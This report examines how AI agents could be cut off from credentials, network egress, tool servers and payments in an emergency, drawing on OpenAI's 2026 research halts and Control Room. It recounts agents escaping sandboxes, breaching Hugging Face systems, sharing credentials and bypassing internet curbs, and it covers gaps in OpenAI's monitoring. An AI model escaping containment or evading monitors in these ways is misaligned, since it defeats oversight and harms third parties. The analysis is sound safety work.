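# Cutting AI agents off from tools, networks and payments in an emergency

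## What an AI agent needs in order to act, and who controls it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions in several steps towards a goal. For example, an agent with the right connections can search for a hotel room, fill in the booking form and pay, whereas a chatbot asked about hotels gives advice. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched an agent called Dots in September 2026. According to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), Dots works through its own virtual computer and can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. Arutz Sheva's *OpenAI משנה כיוון* (2026) reported from the launch that a Dot can keep working on a goal while its user is away from the conversation.

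The model inside an AI agent produces only text. Its effects on the world depend on things that other people control, such as login credentials, network connections, websites and payment accounts. In an emergency, those people might be able to withdraw these things from a large number of agents at once without disrupting chat-only use, in which the model returns text to a person and no software acts on it. Nobody appears to have tried this across the whole industry, so the evidence comes from partial cases.

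### One hotel booking, link by link

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find, book and pay for a room in Lisbon for two nights at under 150 euros a night.

The request goes first to a computer that runs the model, usually one owned by the AI developer or by a cloud provider that resells the model. Along with the request, the model receives a list of tools, which are functions an agent can call, such as web search, email or payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that follows. The model writes a structured call, the host software executes it, and the result returns to the model, where it may affect the next step. For the Lisbon room, the first call might name a room-search function and give the city, the dates and the price ceiling. That call is only text and has no effect until a program reads it.

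The harness is the software around the model that reads the model's tool calls and carries them out. Dots runs in OpenAI's cloud, but a harness can also run on a user's laptop. In September 2026 OpenAI open-sourced the harness behind Dots, ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). OpenAI can switch off the harness it hosts, but it cannot recall a copy on someone else's server. That copy still needs a model, which need not be OpenAI's or run on any company's computers. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) lists vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, which let people run models on their own machines, among the community software projects with the fastest-growing number of contributors.

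Next, the harness has to connect to the hotel platform. The most common open standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a small program that offers tools in a standard format, and the AI application connects to it as a client. The hotel platform, the AI developer or a volunteer may run the server. Stein (2026) reports in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, that an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools. So if a company withdraws its official connection, agents may still have an unofficial one. Stein also notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's Google login, or a code-execution tool with API tokens.

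The agent will need a credential to use the traveller's account on the hotel platform. A credential is a key, token or password that a service accepts as evidence of permission. Dots can also sign in to websites with passwords the user has saved in a service such as 1Password.

All of this traffic has to leave the machine on which the agent runs. Engineers call traffic leaving a computer or cloud account egress. Whoever administers the machine can block egress entirely or allow only approved addresses, and so can the cloud provider that hosts it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular advises firms to send agents through a gateway where staff can inspect their tool calls for odd behaviour. The gateway would also be a convenient place to stop the agents.

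The hotel's website is the counterparty, the service the agent is dealing with. It can refuse the request, but it first has to recognise that an agent sent it. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), warns that agents often act in ways indistinguishable from their users, and that agents using a website's visual interface bypass the controls companies have built around their programming interfaces. A site that cannot tell the agent from the traveller can refuse the agent only by refusing the traveller as well.

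Last, the agent needs a way to pay. Dots users on the Plus plan in the United States can authorise purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. The Geek's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus* reports that important actions, including purchases, need the user's confirmation. If the user pays by card, the card network carries the request and the bank that issued the card approves or declines it. The payment may use an agent payment token, a substitute card number for one agent or agent platform, which the bank can suspend without cancelling the card. If the user pays in a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold the value of a currency, the company that issues the coin may be able to stop a given address from moving its tokens.

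| What the booking needs | Who can withdraw it | What the withdrawal leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | AI developer; cloud provider that resells the model | Other developers' models; models on private machines |
| Harness | Whoever hosts it: AI developer, employer or user | Copies that others host |
| Tool connection | Operator of the MCP server; AI developer; the software service behind the tool | Unofficial servers; access through a browser |
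| Credential | The service that issued it; an identity provider; the user | Other credentials for the same account |
| Egress | Cloud provider; administrator of the machine | Agents on other networks |
| Website | The hotel site | Every other hotel site |
| Payment | User; bank; card network; stablecoin issuer | Bookings that need no payment in advance |

Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who wanted it, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request may be four separate entities. A refusal at any one link in this chain is enough to stop an attempt at the Lisbon booking, but no party in the table controls a link that every agent passes through. Unlike the measures in the other rows, withdrawing the model's output (the first row) also cuts off chat, unless the developer can refuse only the requests that come from agents.

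### Keys, tokens, and revoking against waiting

Of these links, credentials have the most developed systems for withdrawal, because companies were issuing and cancelling them for software long before AI agents existed.

The simplest kind of credential is an API key. An API is the interface through which one program uses another. The key is a long string of characters that the service gives to a customer, whose software sends it with every request. Many keys have no end date and work for whoever holds them until somebody deletes them.

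OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing the password. The traveller clicks "connect", signs in at the hotel platform and agrees to a list of permissions. The platform then issues an access token, a short-lived credential that the harness attaches to each request. It often also issues a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. South reports that the MCP community has settled on a version of this standard, OAuth 2.1, after an initial design that had no authentication. Refresh tokens matter more for agents than for most software, because a long task may continue after its first access token expires.

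Revoking a credential, which means making it invalid before it expires, can stop an agent much sooner than waiting for it to expire. Suppose an access token lasts an hour and a refresh token lasts 30 days, both are issued at 10:00, and something goes wrong at 10:05. If everyone waits, the access token expires at 11:00, but the harness uses the refresh token to get a new access token and the agent carries on, potentially for a month. If the platform revokes the refresh token at 10:05, the harness can't get new access tokens, but the existing one may still work, depending on how the platform's servers check it. Servers that check only the token's digital signature and expiry time will accept it until 11:00, while servers that check a live record for each request will refuse it as soon as the change reaches them.

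The propagation delay is the time between an order to revoke a credential and the moment every service refuses it. In this example it ranges from a few seconds to most of an hour, depending on how the platform's engineers designed the system. The drawback of live checking is that every request depends on the checking system. When that system is down, the service must either let requests through or refuse them all (known as "fail-closed").

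Who can cut off an agent's access depends on who issued its credential. The traveller can usually disconnect the agent in the account settings, and the platform can revoke one token or every token it has issued to a particular AI company. Workplaces often have an identity provider, a service that confirms the identity of users and programs to many other services. South recommends that MCP servers leave permission decisions to such a provider, partly because administrators can then govern agents from one place. Commercial products have begun to offer similar control. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can apply it to a single request, a session, an agent or, at most, one customer's whole company account.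 MuleSoft claims the block holds even against an agent that tries to evade it.

Two features of the present system make it harder to revoke an agent's access completely. After the agent has authenticated to the MCP server, the server must make its own authenticated request to the final service. South notes that the protocol has not fully standardised this second step, which often relies on custom implementations, so revoking the agent's token may leave the credential for the second step valid. MCP has also allowed any client to register with a server and obtain credentials unassisted. South regards this as a security flaw because it produces large numbers of anonymous clients. A service would therefore have trouble identifying the agents of one troubled AI developer in order to revoke only their access.

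Sherlock suggests giving agents credentials that expire at a fixed time and making them request new ones, so access ends without anyone ordering it. With a one-hour token and no refresh token, an agent can keep access for at most an hour before it has to ask again. This also interrupts any longer task that people want the agent to finish.

### How widely people use agents

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. At the same event, the company said that ChatGPT Work and Codex, the products in which users hand over whole tasks, had more than 35 million weekly users, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3 users of these agent products for every 100 users overall. This ratio understates the share of users whose AI can act, because ordinary ChatGPT also calls tools such as web search.

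Codex alone grew from 1.6 million users in early March (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*) to more than 5 million weekly users by 2 June. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), about a fifth of those users were knowledge workers other than developers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers.

AI agents are already used heavily in software development. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, and GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of the largest code-hosting site, tracks how many begin with an agent. The share rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026). @IT gives the September total as 110 million, about six times the March figure. GitHub sells a coding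 agent and so has some interest in the trend, but outside researchers who looked for the traces agents leave in code also found wide adoption. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% of 129,134 GitHub projects had used coding agents, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since written that the share of projects with agent activity more than doubled after late 2025.

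Stein collected 177,436 public MCP tools and found that 67% of them, and 90% of downloads, were related to software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at calls that agents actually made. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls through the company's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Stein's downloads come from public package registries that programmers use, which may explain part of the difference, and a download does not prove that any agent ever called the tool.

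When cutting off an agent, the kind of tool it uses matters more than the industry it works in. Stein sorts tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and "action tools" that change something outside, such as by sending an email or editing a file. Action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or a browser. These are also the hardest tools for a service to switch off from its own side. Most action tools serve medium-stakes work, but Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing exception. According to Latent Space's summary of Anthropic's study, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An emergency order would therefore probably interrupt mostly supervised, reversible work.

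### The proposal, and why not simply turn the models off

The proposal is to cut many agents off at once from what they need to act, while still letting people ask models questions and read the answers. Developers would stop carrying out tool calls. Services and identity providers would revoke agents' credentials, cloud providers would block their outbound network traffic, and banks and card networks would decline their purchases.

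The idea of an off switch for AI became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had got out of its test environment and into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most public discussion since then has been about a complete shutdown. According to IT Brew, this could disrupt critical services that rely on the model, and where companies have built AI into their software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide on a shutdown. Some proposals would control the hardware instead. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested chips that would run only with valid authorisation, according to Axios. Withholding that authorisation would stop a model from holding conversations as well as from taking actions.

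The main argument for cutting off agents while leaving chat running comes from Stein's account of risk. Agents have deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients, and they could do so because they had tools for irreversible actions. A misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot act itself. Stein also observes that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can spread to every agent built on it. This is a reason to cut off many agents together instead of searching for the bad ones. Sparing chat also disrupts fewer people, because chat has over a billion users and agents have far fewer, so whoever has to give the order might do so earlier and on weaker evidence.

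According to GitHub's figures, cutting off AI agents in September would have stopped the source of two in five pull requests. Companies that use agents for customer service or monitoring would have lost those services too. Limiting models to text would also not guarantee safety, since a person can carry out a model's advice by hand.

Others doubt that anyone could do it. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. The table above supports him on the "universal" part. He advises each organisation to control the agents it runs and keep outside agents out of its systems. If enough large organisations did that in the same hour, the result would come close to the proposal, but nobody has the authority to set the time, and nobody has tested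 how well the separate parts would work together.

The speed of a cutoff is the time from the order to the last refusal. This includes the propagation delay but not the hours people spend noticing the problem and arguing about it beforehand. Completeness is the share of agents, and of each agent's routes to action, that the order cuts off. A cutoff can be fast but incomplete. If the hotel platform revoked the agent's token within a minute but a saved password still worked in the agent's browser, the agent could still book the room.

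## OpenAI's halts of tool and network access in 2026

OpenAI repeatedly halted its own agents in 2026. In July and September it did so by withdrawing tools and network access from many of them at once. The halts took place in its research clusters, the groups of computers on which it trains and tests models. OpenAI runs the model, the harness and the network there, so it could cut off any of them without anyone else's agreement. Nearly all the evidence comes from the company's own posts.

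### A pause on one long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI built the model to work unattended for very long periods, and during limited use inside the company it behaved in ways that the usual tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one case it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it got round the limits of its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and published them on GitHub.

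OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that checks a whole session instead of each action alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it described the episode on 20 July.

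The pause made the whole model unavailable, even for plain questions. The session monitor is much more selective because it can stop one agent without affecting other sessions. However, the person who wanted the task done decides whether to restart the agent, and that person may not be the best judge.

### The halt after the Hugging Face incident

At around the same time, agents escaped their sandboxes in a separate set of internal tests, which measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems to look for help with their test questions.

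OpenAI had at least two earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to one of the test runs, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the security team removed exposed credentials, closed a route the agents had used and later rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

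In its response on 5 July, OpenAI withdrew credentials but halted the tests only briefly. Agents went back to the same kind of task with the same reason to get out, and within days they found another way out. They were also passing credentials to one another, so cutting off a single agent would not have removed the access it had already shared.

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it began stopping test runs. The next day it connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face and shut down the container service used for training, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Such containers gave each run its own isolated computer, with tools such as a command line, a browser and a way to install software. The shutdown took those tools from every run that depended on the service, without OpenAI first having to work out which agents had misbehaved. The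 shutdown came 23 days after the first alert but about a day after OpenAI began to understand what had happened.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the wider halt applied to the company's research clusters. OpenAI paused inference (running a trained model to get output) by its frontier, or most advanced, models wherever a run could execute code or had tools with internet access. By this wording, runs that only produced text could continue. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect the functionality or availability of its products.

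OpenAI's halt was close to the proposal to withdraw tools and leave models running, and it shows that one company can do this in its own research systems. OpenAI could sort its runs by what they were able to do because its own staff had set them up. It did not publish how long the halt took to reach every run.

OpenAI restored a more limited path for running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. By OpenAI's own assessment, the new security work caused "great cost and delays", and its published data on computing use show a sharp fall in reinforcement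 learning after 20 July.

### Restrictions on Astra, and where the computing power went

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The restriction applied only to Astra, and researchers responded by using other models. In the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by about 2%.

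This means that in an emergency, withdrawing one model may move agents onto another. That would be harmless if the fault lay only in the withdrawn model, but the problem would continue if the fault lay in something the models shared, such as the sandbox. Agents could also move between companies, since a customer whose agent stopped working could connect its harness to a competitor's model.

In August OpenAI also set a time limit for human decisions. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, before this rule existed, on-call staff had allowed a suspicious run to continue.

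### The September incident

The new rules applied to a real incident on 20 September. OpenAI had given an agent in a training run an offline copy of the web, instead of live internet access, for a search task. The agent got around the network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. According to Clubic, OpenAI's teams received an alert within 15 minutes.

Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, the responders overran it by about two hours. The monitoring worked, and a person knew about the problem early on. The delay came about because OpenAI had expected the run to end automatically, and when it did not, staff were unsure whether anyone should stop it.

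OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It would lift the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having its own testers make further attempts to break the system. Although the company called the incident "a lot less severe" than some of its earlier ones, it halted far more work than it had after the alert of 27 June, when agents were already deep inside an internal service. OpenAI explained that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption failed, OpenAI could no longer rely on the same argument for other runs.

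Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That would put the start at 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the single run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, dates the decision to halt development to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing earlier incidents involving federal government websites. If that date is right, the wider pause lasted about six days, and OpenAI's other frontier work continued for most of a week after the incident.

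OpenAI barred internet access for frontier models when training resumed, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The models kept their tools. The Geek reported that they train on a cached copy of the web, where they learn to open pages, search for information and operate applications. An agent working on stored pages can practise nearly everything except affecting other people's computers. This suits training well, but it would be of little use to a customer who wants to book a hotel room, which requires the hotel's live website.

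| Start | What OpenAI stopped | What could continue | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early summer | Internal use of one long-running model | Other models | Limited access, with a session monitor, several weeks before 20 July |
| 20 July | Research runs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools | Research runs with neither; public products | One workload at a time, still under way on 26 August |
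| 7 August | Astra work that missed stricter security requirements | Astra work that met them; other models | As each workload moved to a more secure environment |
| 20 September, widened by about 25 September | One training run, then training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Less capable models; ChatGPT | 1 October, without live internet access |

### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. OpenAI built the stop into the inference engine, the software that runs a model on the company's chips, because it has only a few of these engines and they all work in much the same way. Its researchers each write their own experiment code and change it constantly, so a stop built into that code would depend on every researcher getting it right.

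*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, which checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. To stop the job, an engineer or a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the same identifier. Control Room then records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse the job's requests, whichever model or server it tries. Other jobs continue as normal.

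OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop. For credentials, this lag is called the propagation delay. It comes from a cache, a short-term store of recent answers, which OpenAI added because the engines handle too many requests to query the central service each time. If an engine checks a job at noon and stores the answer "allowed", and a monitor orders a stop one second later, the engine may keep serving the job until the stored answer expires and the next check returns a refusal. Services that accept an access token until it expires have the same weakness, although their delay can be an hour. OpenAI hopes to reduce its delay to zero.

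An agent could complete a payment or delete a set of files in 35 seconds. Stopping the model's output does not undo those actions, and it may not end the experiment. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the research process may keep running after Control Room has withdrawn its authorisation. Commands that the agent has already issued could therefore finish.

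Control Room is fail-closed. If it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the inference engines deny every request they would normally check with it until it recovers. At the time of the announcement, this applied to all research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider. OpenAI also runs scripts and agents that search its infrastructure for inference engines started without the check, by mistake or on purpose.

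With Control Room, the slow part of the September stop would have taken at most 35 seconds once somebody had decided to stop the run. To speed up that decision, OpenAI lets its monitoring model stop an experiment without waiting for a human when the case is serious enough. In August the company said its goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Automatic stops remove the confusion of September but cause more false alarms. OpenAI has not published how many false alarms it has had or how often it has used Control Room.

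### Research jobs and customers' agents

Control Room covers only research, not the use of ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. The company says it has separate systems for taking down models it serves to the public. Taking down a model would end conversations along with agent actions, as the pause on the long-running model did. These halts did not test how quickly OpenAI could remove only the tools from its products.

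OpenAI also has less control over customers' agents than over its own research jobs. It can require its researchers to register each job and attach a safety case. When a business using the API runs its own harness, OpenAI sees the requests to the model but not necessarily what the harness does with the answers. It could refuse the requests but could not end the program. Commercial stop products such as MuleSoft's work on the customer's side by blocking the agent's credentials.

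Failing closed would also be more disruptive in a public product. When Control Room goes down, OpenAI's researchers lose some time. If ChatGPT depended on a similar service for every request, a fault would cut off more than a billion weekly users, so engineers would be tempted to let requests through during an outage. Checking only requests with tools attached would avoid this, because conversations could continue while agents waited. No public account of Control Room describes a version that works this way.

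### What outsiders have checked

The 35-second figure and the fail-closed behaviour are OpenAI's claims. Clubic noted that no independent body had published a verification of Control Room, and CIOL noted that OpenAI had released no independent test results for different operating conditions. OpenAI has a strong interest in a stop that works and may well be right about its system, but it had also expected the September run to stop automatically.

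Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, have examined part of the monitoring that would trigger a stop. Each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, before Control Room was announced, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

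OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or anything stronger, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. This matters in an emergency because the monitoring cannot prompt Control Room to stop a job it doesn't cover. The estimate describes the monitoring on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review, so the gap is probably smaller now. The public has only a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the published version.

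OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running in July. But OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect new kinds.

### Blocking agents' network traffic

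In each of these incidents, an agent reached a network destination that OpenAI had not meant it to reach, so the other half of OpenAI's response is control over outbound network traffic. Administrators can restrict this traffic with a blocklist, which refuses only the destinations it names, or an allowlist, which refuses all destinations except those it names. An allowlist is safer in an emergency because nobody has to guess where an agent will go next, and an administrator can cut off a whole group of machines by emptying the list.

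Few useful agents can work with an empty allowlist. Before July, OpenAI's research environment allowed indirect access through an internal mirror, a company-run copy of the public libraries from which programmers install software. It also let some runs read internet content through a web cache under central rules. In July the agents reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had provided for a legitimate purpose, so an allowlist's security depends on the security of each service on it.

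OpenAI designed its later controls to allow for the failure of any one barrier. After the September incident, it added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the agent's access, and let the environment look up only approved domain names. It then sent teams of its own agents to attack the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before restarting on 1 October. It reported finding no route to the internet that was both trivial for agents to exploit and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice.

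Sherlock recommends that firms use a monitored gateway, which gives all permitted traffic a single exit that the operator can close. In October the US standards agency NIST, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, recommended routing agents' network access through one, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. A company with thousands of agents can close one gateway much more quickly than it can find and stop each agent, provided that none of them has another way out.

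Cloud providers could in principle do the same to their customers' agents, because they control the network between customers' virtual machines and the internet. A provider could suspend a customer's account, block outgoing traffic from particular machines, or refuse connections to chosen destinations, such as a payment company. Agents that run on the provider's own agent service would be the easiest to cut off, since the provider already knows they are agents.

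Other agents are much harder to pick out. A travel company might rent three virtual machines, one to run its website, one to download room prices every night and one to run an agent that books rooms. All three send encrypted requests to hotel platforms. The provider can see the destination, volume and timing of the traffic but usually cannot read the requests, so the price downloader and the agent may look nearly identical. Blocking the provider's connections to AI developers would stop the agent if it used a hosted model, but it would also stop any customer-service chatbot that relied on the same developer. Blocking all three machines would also take down the company's website.

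The travel company could solve this by putting its agent on a separate network address and telling the provider. OpenAI's job identifiers similarly label each job before anything goes wrong. Cloud customers have little reason to label their agents today, and someone running a harmful agent would want to avoid labeling it.

Two cases linked to OpenAI show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whose agents they are dealing with. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers investigating suspicious edits to a German wiki found that 98.5% of them came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Many organisations run software on Azure, so the addresses alone could not identify the source. Account names such as "OpenAIResearcher" helped connect the edits to the company, but an agent could use a less revealing name.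 In the other case, the AI evaluator Transluce described agents that appeared to come from OpenAI and had tried unsuccessfully to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI needed months to trace what its agents had done, even with its own logs. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was working through petabytes of activity records. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

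## ChatGPT browsing, plugins and other agent features withdrawn from the public

OpenAI's research halts mostly inconvenienced its own staff. Taking something out of a released product is harder, because customers lose something they rely on and may leave for a competitor. AI developers have done it several times, usually because of copyright, cost or a contract, and once because the US government ordered it.

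### Browsing in ChatGPT, July 2023

In mid-2023, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use Browse with Bing, a test feature that let ChatGPT search the web before answering. It was an early, very limited agent that could look things up in several steps but could not book or buy anything.

OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature on 3 July 2023 because ChatGPT might supply the full text of a web page if a user asked for it, which was a problem for publishers who charge for their articles. OpenAI's Michael Schade wrote in a help article, which CMSWire quoted, that the company had acted "out of an abundance of caution" while it fixed the fault. Subscribers found out from a pop-up on the ChatGPT screen. OpenAI's public post about the change, which Digital Trends (2023) reproduced, is dated 4 July, the day after the shutdown.

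Subscribers could still talk to ChatGPT, but it had no information from after September 2021, according to BeInCrypto. Plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, were in testing at the same time and stayed available. Browsing returned in late September 2023, about twelve weeks after OpenAI removed it, and OpenAI now let website owners identify and block ChatGPT's visits.

Among withdrawals from public products, this one comes closest to the proposal to cut off agents and leave chat running. Everyone who had the tool lost it without warning, but they could still chat. It was also an easy case, because the feature was experimental, read-only and limited to paying users, so few businesses can have depended on it.

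### The end of plugins, 2024

Plugins launched in March 2023 and were the first way for other companies' tools to act inside ChatGPT, according to Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*. OpenAI began retiring them on 19 March 2024, when users could no longer install new plugins or start conversations with them. Users could continue old conversations until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum.

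OpenAI withdrew plugins for a commercial reason. It had introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could also call outside services, and users preferred them. The plugin store held about a thousand plugins, whereas the GPT Store opened in January 2024 with hundreds of thousands of GPTs, by Drag's count. OpenAI said that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* (2024). In 2025 OpenAI adopted MCP and added connectors to workplace software. By 2026 it was using the term "plug-ins" again, for the services that its Dots agent can reach.

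The retirement therefore removed a product name and a store, while ChatGPT's ability to act through other services grew. The two-step closure would suit an emergency in which the danger came from new tasks. It would be a poor way to stop agents already causing harm, since OpenAI let existing conversations continue for three weeks.

### Claude subscriptions and outside agents, April 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that people use to manage email, browse the web and control home devices. Many of its users ran it on Anthropic's Claude models through a monthly subscription. Anthropic had priced those subscriptions for use by people, and an agent running overnight can use far more computing power than a person typing.

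On the evening of Friday 3 April 2026, Anthropic emailed subscribers that their plans would stop covering OpenClaw at 3pm Eastern time the next day, according to *Anthropic essentially bans OpenClaw from Claude by making subscribers pay extra* (Peters, 2026). Coverage of other companies' harnesses would end in the following weeks. Anthropic's consumer terms had prohibited this kind of use since at least February 2024, but the company had rarely enforced them, according to HEAL Security (2026).

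Users could keep the same agent on the same model by buying extra usage or switching to an API key, but for some this meant paying up to 50 times as much per month, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called Anthropic's decision a betrayal of open-source developers. By 14 May Anthropic had announced that paid plans would support outside harnesses again, with a separate monthly credit to cover their use, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

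Anthropic only charged extra for using OpenClaw with a Claude login, and the same login continued to work for ordinary conversations. Anthropic must therefore have had some way of recognising requests from an outside harness. In an emergency it could use the same method to refuse those requests, and this case suggests it could do so within a day. The method would probably work less well against a harness whose developer wanted to hide it. It would also miss Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, unless Anthropic chose to include it.

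### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with the help of AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

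OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and withheld future models in the meantime. This was a commercial dispute with no attack in progress, so the 76 days don't show how quickly OpenAI could refuse one customer's requests if it had to.

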